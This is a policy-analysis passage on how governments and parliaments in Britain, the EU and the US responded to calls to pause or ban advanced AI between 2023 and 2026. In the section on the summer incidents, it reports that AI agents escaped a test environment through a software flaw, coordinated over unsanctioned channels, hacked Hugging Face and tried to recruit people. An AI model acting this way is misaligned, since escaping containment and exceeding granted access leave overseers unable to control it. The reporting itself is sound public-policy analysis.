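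The government had a new answer by 26 June, when Lord Harries of Pentregarth asked in the Lords what it was doing towards a global agreement on advanced AI. The technology minister, Viscount Camrose, pointed to an international summit planned for the autumn, according to Hansard (2023), the official record of Parliament.

The Lords debated advanced AI at length on 24 July, as recorded in Hansard's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Lord Ravensdale had proposed a non-binding motion that the House take note of the technology, its risks and possible regulation. Lord Skidelsky quoted from the pause letter, but described the pause as a government-imposed moratorium on systems more powerful than ChatGPT, whereas the letter named GPT-4. Replying for the government, Camrose spoke about guardrails, technical standards and ways of checking that AI systems are trustworthy.

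### Brussels and Berlin

The European Parliament was already working on the AI Act when the letter appeared. The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. A model like GPT-4 did not fit that design well, because people can use it for almost anything. Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) reported on 13 April 2023 that the Parliament's negotiators rejected a moratorium and that the Parliament would instead add general-purpose AI to the Act.

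Four days later, twelve Members of the European Parliament explained their position in an open letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. They included the two lead negotiators on the Act, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, and came from five political groups, from the Greens to the conservative ECR. They shared some of the pause letter's concerns but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They accepted what they called its core message, that powerful AI was developing fast and needed significant political attention, though the pause letter's signatories had asked for much more than attention.

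The twelve members promised to write rules into the AI Act for foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many purposes. This was their main promise, and they were in a position to keep it because they were drafting the law. They asked the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and President Biden to convene a global summit to agree on principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI. They also asked laboratories to keep control of what they were building, and invited other countries, including undemocratic ones, to show restraint. No other official response from the spring of 2023 addressed the pause letter's concern about control so directly.

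Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, gave an interview to *Bild am Sonntag* on 16 April. The headline of *WISSING-Interview* (Block and Uhlenbroich, 2023) was that AI systems must support people and not manipulate them. Tagesspiegel (2023) reported that Wissing wanted regulation at the European level, and that most respondents to a poll favoured stricter rules for developing AI. The computer scientists' call for a moratorium also appears in a German parliamentary document, the Bundestag's *Drucksache 20/9159*, as background to the debate over the AI Act.

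Wissing supported European rules, but Table.Media's *Wissing standardizers should regulate AI models* (2023) reported that he wanted to leave the regulation of models to standards bodies. By November 2023 the Parliament and the member states were in open dispute over foundation models. Germany, France and Italy, the three largest economies in the EU, were resisting even the alternative to a pause that the Parliament had offered. That month they jointly proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties for breaking them.

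### The Bletchley summit

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The twelve European parliamentarians had wanted von der Leyen and Biden to convene such a meeting, but Sunak convened one first. The German government told a parliamentary committee that ministers from 28 states met representatives of business, science and civil society on the first day, and a smaller group of leaders met on the second (Bundestag, *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung vom 15. November 2023*, 2023). The participating states had agreed on the communiqué in advance.

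The United States, China and the EU all supported that communiqué, the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories accepted that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They listed problems of control, where a system does not do what people intend, among the possible causes, and admitted that nobody fully understands what such models can do. This was close to the pause letter's diagnosis, though the governments' ministers had declined to take up a pause. The signatories agreed to identify risks together, build a shared scientific understanding of them and develop their own policies. The declaration was not a treaty and imposed no requirements on companies.

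On the second day, several governments and leading AI companies agreed that public bodies should help test new models before and after release. Britain had already turned a government task force into the AI Safety Institute to do this. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, later told a UK Parliament committee that the institute could already evaluate models, while the EU's new AI Office would need two to three years to become fully functional. The committee's chair also asked her how a one-clause bill requiring regulators to have due regard to the White Paper's principles could stifle innovation. Britain had moved faster than the EU partly because it was not trying to pass a law. The institute could test a model only if the developer gave it access, and it had no power to stop a release.

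The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced something closer to a pause. Sixteen companies promised to set limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it within those limits. Like the pause Altman had described to Hawley, this one would begin when a company found a danger rather than on a fixed date. However, the companies set the limits themselves, and no government could penalise them for breaking the promise.

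At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the leaders' declaration. Twycross (2025), a minister in Britain's culture department, wrote to Lord Effingham that July that the government had agreed with much of the text but had wanted more practical clarity about global governance and more attention to national security. Both countries also removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. A British minister told the Lords on 23 June 2026 that the country was still working through the summit series and with national AI security institutes around the world (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

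### President Biden's executive order

Two days before the summit, on 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It covered subjects from immigration to civil rights, but its main provision for frontier AI was a reporting requirement. Companies developing or planning to develop very large models had to tell the federal government about their training plans and how they protected the models from theft. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things. The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, which Matheny had recommended to the Senate in April while arguing that a verifiable pause was close to impossible.

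The order used computation to decide which models counted, because an official can measure that before anyone knows what a model can do. The unit is the operation, a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside the model) and each token (a fragment of text that the model learns from):

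computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens would therefore use about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Biden's order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not have covered this one. The threshold was much lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because someone might use them to design a pathogen.

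Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report. Such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed, and longer in practice.

Outside researchers have estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The threshold was around five times higher and covered roughly the systems whose training the pause letter had asked laboratories to stop. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception. But a company that had reported could continue training. The order set no safety standard for the model and did not create the licences that senators had discussed in May.

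The reporting duty also depended on who was president. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. He revoked the order that day, so the duty had lasted less than 15 months.

### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Parliament and the member states settled their dispute in December 2023, mostly in the Parliament's favour. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, which the Parliament had called foundation models, began to apply a year later.

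The Act has two levels of duties. Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Developers who release a model openly and free of charge are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that could spread through the European market or society.

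The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. GPT-4 and the 400-billion-parameter model in the example would both exceed this threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than the law presumes, and the Commission can add a smaller model to the list because of its capabilities. The law therefore combines the two tests that Altman had described to Ossoff, using computation as the default and capability to make exceptions.

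Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. The Act's preamble lists unintended loss of control among the dangers, in nearly the same words as the Bletchley Declaration.

The Act comes closer to a halt than the other two measures. If a developer does not deal with a serious risk, the Commission can restrict the model's availability in the EU or order the developer to withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover the sale and use of models in Europe, so they would not stop a laboratory in California from training a more powerful system, the kind of training the signatories wanted to stop in 2023.

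The AI Act is also the only one of the three measures that is binding in late 2026. In July 2025, independent experts gave the Commission a code of practice that describes how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce the duties from 2 August 2026, and developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. There has been little time to see whether the Commission will use its strongest powers.

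### How far the pause got

The pause reached the second step of uptake, legislative debate. Officials mentioned it on the record in Washington, London, Brussels and Berlin, and legislators debated it in two Senate hearings and, more briefly, in the House of Lords. None of them cited a bill or motion that would have imposed it, though an obscure one may exist.

| Proposal | What it asked of developers | Highest step reached | Position in late 2026 |
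|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Debated | No government adopted it |
| Bletchley Declaration and testing institutes | Voluntary access for government testers | Adopted as government policy | Summits and institutes continue, with more stress on security |
| Biden's executive order | Reports on training, security and test results | In force | Revoked in January 2025 |
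| AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Documentation for all; testing and risk reduction for the largest | In force | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |

There was also little debate. Rounds had made up his mind before he asked his witnesses, and the Judiciary subcommittee spent only a few minutes on the pause near the end of a long morning. Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the letter's organisers had failed to get a pause but might be succeeding in a longer effort to slow AI down, because they had made it more normal to express deep fears about the technology.

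Governments took up the problem behind the letter more than they took up the pause. They endorsed a warning about losing control of AI at Bletchley, and European lawmakers wrote one into the AI Act. This counts against the prediction of neglect, at least for these governments. It also counts against attachment, because the problem moved up the agenda without the pause.

Substitution is the better description of how governments responded, although the letter had also asked for audits and oversight, and the AI Act was under way long before the letter appeared. The best evidence comes from the hearings, where Matheny and Altman both declined the pause and recommended licensing instead, which several senators also preferred. The policy the United States adopted five months later was weaker. It required companies to report, whereas the senators had discussed a licence that the government could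 revoke.

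## How far did the call for a ban get in the UK Parliament?

The pause letter led to questions and a debate in Parliament in 2023, but apparently to no bill. Less than eleven months after the superintelligence statement came out, a Labour MP introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it. The government refused, although by the end of November 2026 the prime minister was himself warning about losing control of AI.

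The Labour government had shown little willingness to pass even milder laws. Its 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the most powerful AI models, but in December 2025 the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, told MPs that the technology secretary would not commit to an AI bill and had promised to legislate where needed.

### One voice in Westminster Hall

MPs first discussed a ban at any length on 10 December 2025, seven weeks after the statement. They met in Westminster Hall, a second debating room where MPs can press a minister but cannot vote on the subject. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened the debate on AI safety by warning that developers could lose control of their systems. He wanted an AI bill and perhaps a select committee on AI, but did not ask for a ban.

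According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings, 15 MPs made speeches before the minister replied. Only Ben Lake, of the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru, called for a ban. He said that Hinton and Bengio wanted one until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and with some human and democratic control. This is close to the wording of the superintelligence statement, though Lake did not name it. He added his own condition that a ban would have to be global and include the United States and China. He argued that Britain should bring them together at another summit like Bletchley, because the later summits had put growth first.

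Most of the others spoke about different problems, such as chatbots that give children dangerous advice, faked sexual images, voice-cloning scams and the use of novelists' work without payment. One MP described an AI replica of himself that he had just shut down because it made more work than it saved. Shockat Adam, another independent, said the question was how to make AI safe, not whether to halt it.

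Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, said it was "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to expect hostile states to observe international protocols on AI. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI at the point of use, such as in a bank or a hospital. He also praised the AI Security Institute, which had by then tested more than 30 models. In response to Lake's point about international action, he listed British work at the G7, the OECD and the UN, but did not mention a ban.

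Five days later Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who would introduce the bill, published *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* on the website LabourList (Sobel, 2025). At that stage he was arguing for regulation.

### The Lords take it up

The House of Lords discussed superintelligence four times in less than four weeks. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, began on 8 January 2026 with a short debate on whether advanced AI would stay safe and controllable. According to the House of Lords Library, his question quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Fairfax called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity. He asked for a British ban and an international prohibition (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

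On 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked an oral question about superintelligent AI. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the minister first answered that there was "ongoing debate regarding its definition and whether it is achievable". Doubt about whether superintelligence is achievable weakens the case for banning it. But Westminster Brief also reports that, when another peer asked about economic risks, the minister said the AI Security Institute was tracking capabilities that would test the limits of human control, and called this one of the most pertinent questions about superintelligence.

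Three days later Hunt had nearly an hour for a debate of his own, and this time the ban was the subject.

### The moratorium debate of 29 January

Hunt asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. This was a question for short debate, which ends with a minister's reply and no vote. Ten members spoke before the minister. In the transcript (Parallel Parliament, 2026), five supported a moratorium or something very like it, four were against and one was in between.

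| Speaker | Affiliation | View of a moratorium | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Hunt | Labour | For | Britain to lead talks on an international agreement |
| Lord Strasburger | Liberal Democrat | For | A moratorium and binding international rules |
| Bishop of Hereford | Church of England | For | A halt until people can shut such machines down safely |
| Baroness Foster | Non-affiliated | For | Verifiable commitments from all major AI nations |
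| Lord Clement-Jones | Liberal Democrat | For, in effect | Limits on development, not only on use |
| Baroness Neville-Jones | Conservative | Desirable, but impossible for now | Duties on companies and researchers to report what they are doing |
| Lord Tarassenko | Crossbench (no party) | Against | An ethics commission, and consultation on compulsory testing |
| Lord Stevenson | Labour | Against | A stronger regulatory structure |
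| Lord Patel | Crossbench | Against | Measured regulation with other countries |
| Lord Markham | Conservative | Against a one-sided one | Heavy spending on monitoring and kill switches |

Peers choose whether to speak in such a debate, so the five-to-four margin is weak evidence of what the House as a whole thought. Neville-Jones and three of the four opponents accepted that superintelligence could be very dangerous, but disagreed with Hunt about whether a moratorium would work. Tarassenko, an engineer who had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute, thought it would be unenforceable. Markham feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would develop superintelligence first if the West stopped alone. Neville-Jones expected the United States to obstruct any agreement while Donald Trump was president.

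Stevenson objected on principle, saying that inquiry was deeply ingrained in human nature. He asked the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress the development of superintelligence.

Anticipating doubts about feasibility, Hunt pointed to Cold War nuclear arms reductions and the Chemical Weapons Convention as agreements that states had reached in equally bad times. He also used an argument that the Conservative peer Baroness Harding had made on 26 January. In the 1980s, a committee under Mary Warnock recommended a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive for research, when scientists could manage only about two days. Britain therefore had a rule before it had the technology, and Harding thought the rule later helped British embryo research to flourish. The comparison supports setting limits early, but it is weaker support for an international moratorium, because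 Warnock's rule was national and did not stop scientists from doing anything they could already do.

Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and wrongly told the House that every country had signed it within two years. The protocol opened for signature in 1987, but it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it.

Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, was the only speaker who clearly cited the superintelligence statement. She said that 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 other people had called for a prohibition until there was scientific and public consensus, and she took this as a sign of global momentum. Clement-Jones repeated the statement's two conditions almost word for word, but attributed them to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a separate appeal that he had joined. Nobody mentioned the pause letter,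 but Hunt and Foster both cited a recent remark by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said at Davos that he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one.

Hunt's best evidence was a quotation from the government's own AI Security Institute, which accepted in a December 2025 report that unintended behaviour could, in the worst case, lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems".

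Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, said existing regulators would deal with most AI systems at the point of use because they understood the risks in their own sectors. She said the AI Security Institute was testing models, sharing the results with developers and supporting a £15 million alignment research programme. She said she could not speculate about legislation. She ended by arguing that Britain would be safest if it was competitive in AI, because it mattered who built the models. She never used the word "moratorium" and did not tell Hunt or Stevenson whether the government supported one.

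Before Lloyd defended regulating AI at the point of use, Clement-Jones had argued that nobody can regulate how a system is used once it is more intelligent than people in every field, because nobody can control it. Lloyd's reply did not address this argument. Regulation at the point of use works for a diagnostic tool, whose effects on patients a health regulator can examine. It is much less useful if the danger arises inside a laboratory before anyone uses the system.

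On 3 February, the Labour peer Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence to arrive. Lord Leong, answering for the government, said some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Eight days earlier, his colleague had stressed doubts about whether superintelligence was achievable. The government's policy had not changed, however, and Leong promised to legislate carefully, "where necessary", and without stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

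### The summer incidents

In the summer, the government's main plan for legislation was still about growth. When peers asked about an AI law on 16 July, the minister pointed to a forthcoming regulation for growth bill, according to UK Parliament.

That month, several of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, got out of a test. In a letter to Narayan on 4 September, Onwurah described how the agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, the platform that hosts AI models and data (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough or the government was considering legal requirements.

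Andy Burnham was now prime minister, and Narayan had become a minister attending Cabinet, responsible only for AI. On 7 September, in *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) gave Parliament an unusually detailed account of the summer's incidents, which OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported. In one case, an agent had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days through unintended channels. Some had tried to get real people to do things for them.

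Narayan also played down the incidents, noting that they had all happened in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately lowered. He thought existing security practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. But he warned that AI could become a significant risk to public safety if capabilities advanced faster than the techniques for controlling it. The government would spend £115 million on two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents.

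The incidents were what Kingdon calls a focusing event, and they put control of AI systems on the government's agenda. Narayan's diagnosis affected what could follow, because if ordinary security measures would have stopped the agents, the natural response is better security. A ban makes more sense to someone who believes that no available method would contain a much more capable system.

### Sobel's bill

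Sobel introduced his bill on Tuesday 8 September, the day after Narayan's statement. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it and published the text in advance, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported. According to its long title, ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems and create powers to monitor and control them.

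Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP up to ten minutes in the Commons chamber, at a busy time of day, to argue for a new law. One opponent may speak for as long. If the House then gives permission, the MP presents the bill and names a day for its second reading, the first full debate on it. MPs often give permission without a vote, so a bill's introduction does not show that most of them support it.

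Nearly all such bills fail after this point. Private members' bills, meaning those from MPs who are not ministers, have priority on only 13 Fridays in a session, and the winners of an annual ballot get the best places. A bill lower on the list may not come up before the House stops for the day, and a single MP can then block it by calling out "object". The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, and MLex both told readers that such bills seldom become law. MPs use them mainly to draw attention to an issue, and sometimes to persuade a government to take over the idea.

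On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers, about 5 percent of the two Houses, wrote to Burnham asking him to back the bill. The government answered that it was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). In January, Clement-Jones had counted more than 100 parliamentarians behind ControlAI's wider campaign, when its demands also included licensing and safety tests. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since some supporters may not have received the letter in time.

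The refusal did not rule out narrower measures. Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons business and science committee, on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He did not mention the bill or name any intervention. Five days later the Foreign Office answered a question from Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative, about talks with other governments on the dangers of superintelligent AI. In the reply, published by UK Parliament, it again said that existing regulators would handle most systems at the point of use, and that the AI Security Institute was working with its counterparts abroad. The wording on regulation is nearly identical to Lloyd's from January, despite the summer's incidents.

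The government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 8 October 2026).

The Commons had listed the bill's second reading for Friday 13 November, but MPs probably did not debate it. Less than a week later, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, called Lake's debate of 19 November the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. That would have been wrong if MPs had just held a full debate there on banning superintelligence. By early December, the bill had moved no closer to becoming law since Sobel introduced it.

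### Lake's second attempt

Lake had obtained time from the Backbench Business Committee, which chooses debate subjects on behalf of MPs outside the government. He had planned a similar speech a few weeks earlier, which Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, announced for the evening of 26 October. If the November debate was the first, the October one either did not go ahead or was not a full debate.

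His requests were more modest than a year before in Westminster Hall, when he had wanted a global prohibition. Now, according to Davies, he intended to ask the government to "restrict" the development of what he called runaway machine intelligence, bring in binding rules for the most powerful systems, and use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek international regulation. He also had more evidence to point to, with Davies reporting that AI agents had breached government systems in Australia and the United States.

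Restriction could still include prohibition, so the change may have been only in tone. It did bring Lake closer to what a group of senior backbenchers had recommended the day before.

### A power to stop

Byrne's committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had opened its inquiry into AI on 13 October. MPs first heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left over safety, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The MPs then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from the AI Security Institute and civil servants.

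The committee published its report on 18 November. It has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, so its recommendations carry more political weight than a bill from one MP, although ministers are free to reject them. In Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the members concluded that the most capable models were advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage the risks, and that Britain had no legislative framework for their safety. They identified ten gaps and made recommendations for closing each one:

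- no definition of which harms and risks are acceptable
- no legal power to demand access to models
- no independent check on companies' safety claims
- too little control over training, containment and use inside the company before release
- no requirement to prove safety before release
- no compulsory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or halt deployment
- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
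- inadequate liability and redress
- too little protection for whistleblowers

The closest any parliamentary body came to the ban was identifying the lack of a power to halt deployment. Unlike a ban, such a power would let developers go ahead unless an authority found a reason to intervene in a particular case. The fourth gap concerns an earlier stage of development, training, which the pause letter wanted to halt. The committee also recognised that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction, which limits what either kind of law could do.

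The report's summary contains no call to prohibit superintelligence. The committee argues there that growth depends on safety, because people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust. For the longer term, it wanted a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention on AI safety. It asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027, during its G20 presidency. Ministers normally have two months to reply to a select committee, so the government's answer should come in January 2027.

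Another committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had called for stronger AI regulation in September, but to address a different problem. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), its MPs and peers concentrated on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy when AI harms them. The report is not evidence that Parliament was responding to the danger of losing control of AI.

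### What the government offered instead

On 12 October, the government had begun to give details of its alternative to a ban. Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. After talks with the laboratories and the US government, Britain had kept its pre-release access to the most powerful models, and the AI Security Institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Departments would plan how to respond when AI agents caused serious harm. A taskforce under Lord Vallance, reporting to the prime minister, would lead the wider work.

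One proposal could lead to legislation. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. Narayan said ministers were considering how to strengthen its rules so that operators better understood "loss of control risks" and protected themselves against them, for example by reporting near misses. That would put the control problem into British law for the first time, but the duties would fall mainly on organisations that AI might harm, and the bill would not stop anyone building a more powerful system.

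Burnham went further in describing the danger. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that he had received a letter from the AI Security Institute the day before. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the institute told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It believed that, without a change of course, AI might improve more quickly than people's means of overseeing and controlling it, though it was highly uncertain. PoliticsHome reported the warning under the headline *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026).

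Burnham said that humans had to remain in control of the technology, and proposed four principles as the start of an international conversation:

1. People control AI at every level, can tell when it is going wrong and can intervene.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside the laboratories.
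4. Governments aim to get the greatest benefit from AI while reducing its dangers.

The first principle, read strictly, would forbid a superintelligence that nobody could control. But Burnham attached no law or penalty to it, and did not say what should happen if a developer could not meet it. He had said in September that AI would be at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, which begins after the summit in Miami. He expected the decisive choices to be made in that period. He told the committee that the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, had taken part in the discussions behind the principles, and that some people in the industry now thought governments had to intervene.

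### Britain on the steps of uptake

| Problem or proposal | Highest step by early December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over advanced AI, as a problem | Adopted as government policy | Narayan's two statements and Burnham's principles |
| Prohibition on superintelligence | Put into a bill | Sobel's bill, which the government does not support |
| International moratorium | Debated | Lords debate of 29 January 2026 |
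| Power to halt the deployment of a model | Passed by a committee | *Guardrails for growth* |
| Loss-of-control measures in the cyber security bill | Mentioned on the record | Under consideration by ministers |
| Testing by the AI Security Institute | Adopted as government policy | Voluntary for developers |

The ban reached the third step, one further than the pause did. This somewhat supports the attachment prediction, because Fairfax, Hunt, Lake and Sobel all took up the problem and the ban together. But one determined MP with a draft can get that far, and no committee or chamber has endorsed the ban.

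Between January and November 2026, ministers came to accept the control problem more openly, but throughout that time they offered testing and existing regulators instead of a ban, later adding incident response. This was a clearer case of substitution than in 2023. The substitutes are weak because testing still depends on the developers' consent.

A change of government would not clearly make a ban more likely. Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives in the Commons, was more sceptical of international limits than Narayan. Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrats' technology spokesperson in the Commons, asked for an AI safety agency, although Clement-Jones and Strasburger had gone further in the Lords. Members of several parties support a ban, but almost none of them speak for their party in the Commons.

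## How did the US Congress and the White House respond to the call for a ban?

Congress barely considered a ban for more than ten months after the superintelligence statement came out. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence, and by early December there were also three milder proposals for controlling frontier AI. President Trump resisted calls for new regulation, but his administration had already used export controls to take two AI models off the market for almost three weeks.

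### A slow start

Tegmark had hoped the statement would stigmatise the race to superintelligence until the American government stepped in. At the time, its clearest support in Congress was the signature of Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and no senator or party leader seems to have adopted the demand. As late as 3 September 2026, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. That description overlooks Beyer or doesn't count him as prominent, but it suggests that Congress had not spent the previous winter debating a ban.

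The Trump administration was trying to limit AI regulation. In December 2025, seven weeks after the call for a ban, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. California had just passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The administration considered such rules too burdensome, so it was unlikely to support a ban.

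Congress had a bill that addressed superintelligence more than three weeks before the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on it. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the Senate hearing on Altman and the pause in May 2023, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test the most advanced AI systems, and a developer that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would also propose options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalisation.

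Their bill gained support slowly. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, signed on in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), she might have enough influence to get the bill considered, because she sat on the committee responsible for it and chaired a subcommittee, but opposition from the AI industry could still stop it.

Sanders first tried to slow AI down by stopping the construction of new data centres, which house the computers that train and run it. In a Senate speech on 25 February, he called AI and robotics the start of the most profound technological revolution in history, according to the Congressional Record (2026). A month later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to place a moratorium on new data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of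 Sen. Bernie Sanders, presented the measure as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity and repeated the pause letter's appeal to governments to institute a moratorium.

Sanders introduced the Senate version alone. *S. 4214* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would halt data centre construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The moratorium does well on Kingdon's test of feasibility because inspectors can identify a construction site more easily than a superintelligence. It addresses the danger less well, because laboratories could keep training stronger systems in existing data centres, while hospitals and other ordinary users would also run short of computing power.

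In June, Sanders was still complaining that Congress had done nothing since 1,000 experts signed the 2023 letter, according to Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world's biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026). He was roughly right about laws on frontier AI. He was also bringing American and Chinese AI scientists to the Capitol.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September, Sanders and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They cited incidents that summer in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match human reasoning in every area.

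Reports differ on when the two lawmakers introduced the bill. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives 3 September. But a release that day from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls it "forthcoming legislation", and Axios noted that the full text was not out yet. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, gives 23 September, the day the sponsors presented the finished text.

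The later date is more likely to be right, though the bill may have been filed slightly after the press call. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) still described the proposal as "as-yet unnumbered" on the afternoon of 23 September, and Congress numbers a bill when a member formally files it.

The bill combines the main demands of both documents. It would prohibit building superintelligence, as the superintelligence statement demands, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Like the pause letter, it calls for an immediate halt to work on advanced AI. The halt would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would also work with the State Department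 on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

The bill's ban and pause are both stricter than the proposals they were modeled on. Unlike the statement's prohibition, the ban has no conditions for lifting it and would end only if a later Congress repealed it. The pause has no set length, and an administration could shorten or prolong it by filling posts in the new department quickly or slowly.

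Sanders's office also answered people who consider any halt unthinkable by pointing out that Meta and OpenAI had said in 2025 that they would stop development if they could not continue safely, and that Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023. In his view, none of them had done anything meaningful to back up these promises, so the bill would hold the companies to them. But the companies had promised to stop if they found a particular danger, whereas the bill would first stop everyone working above a certain scale and then let a regulator look for dangers.

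### Who supported it

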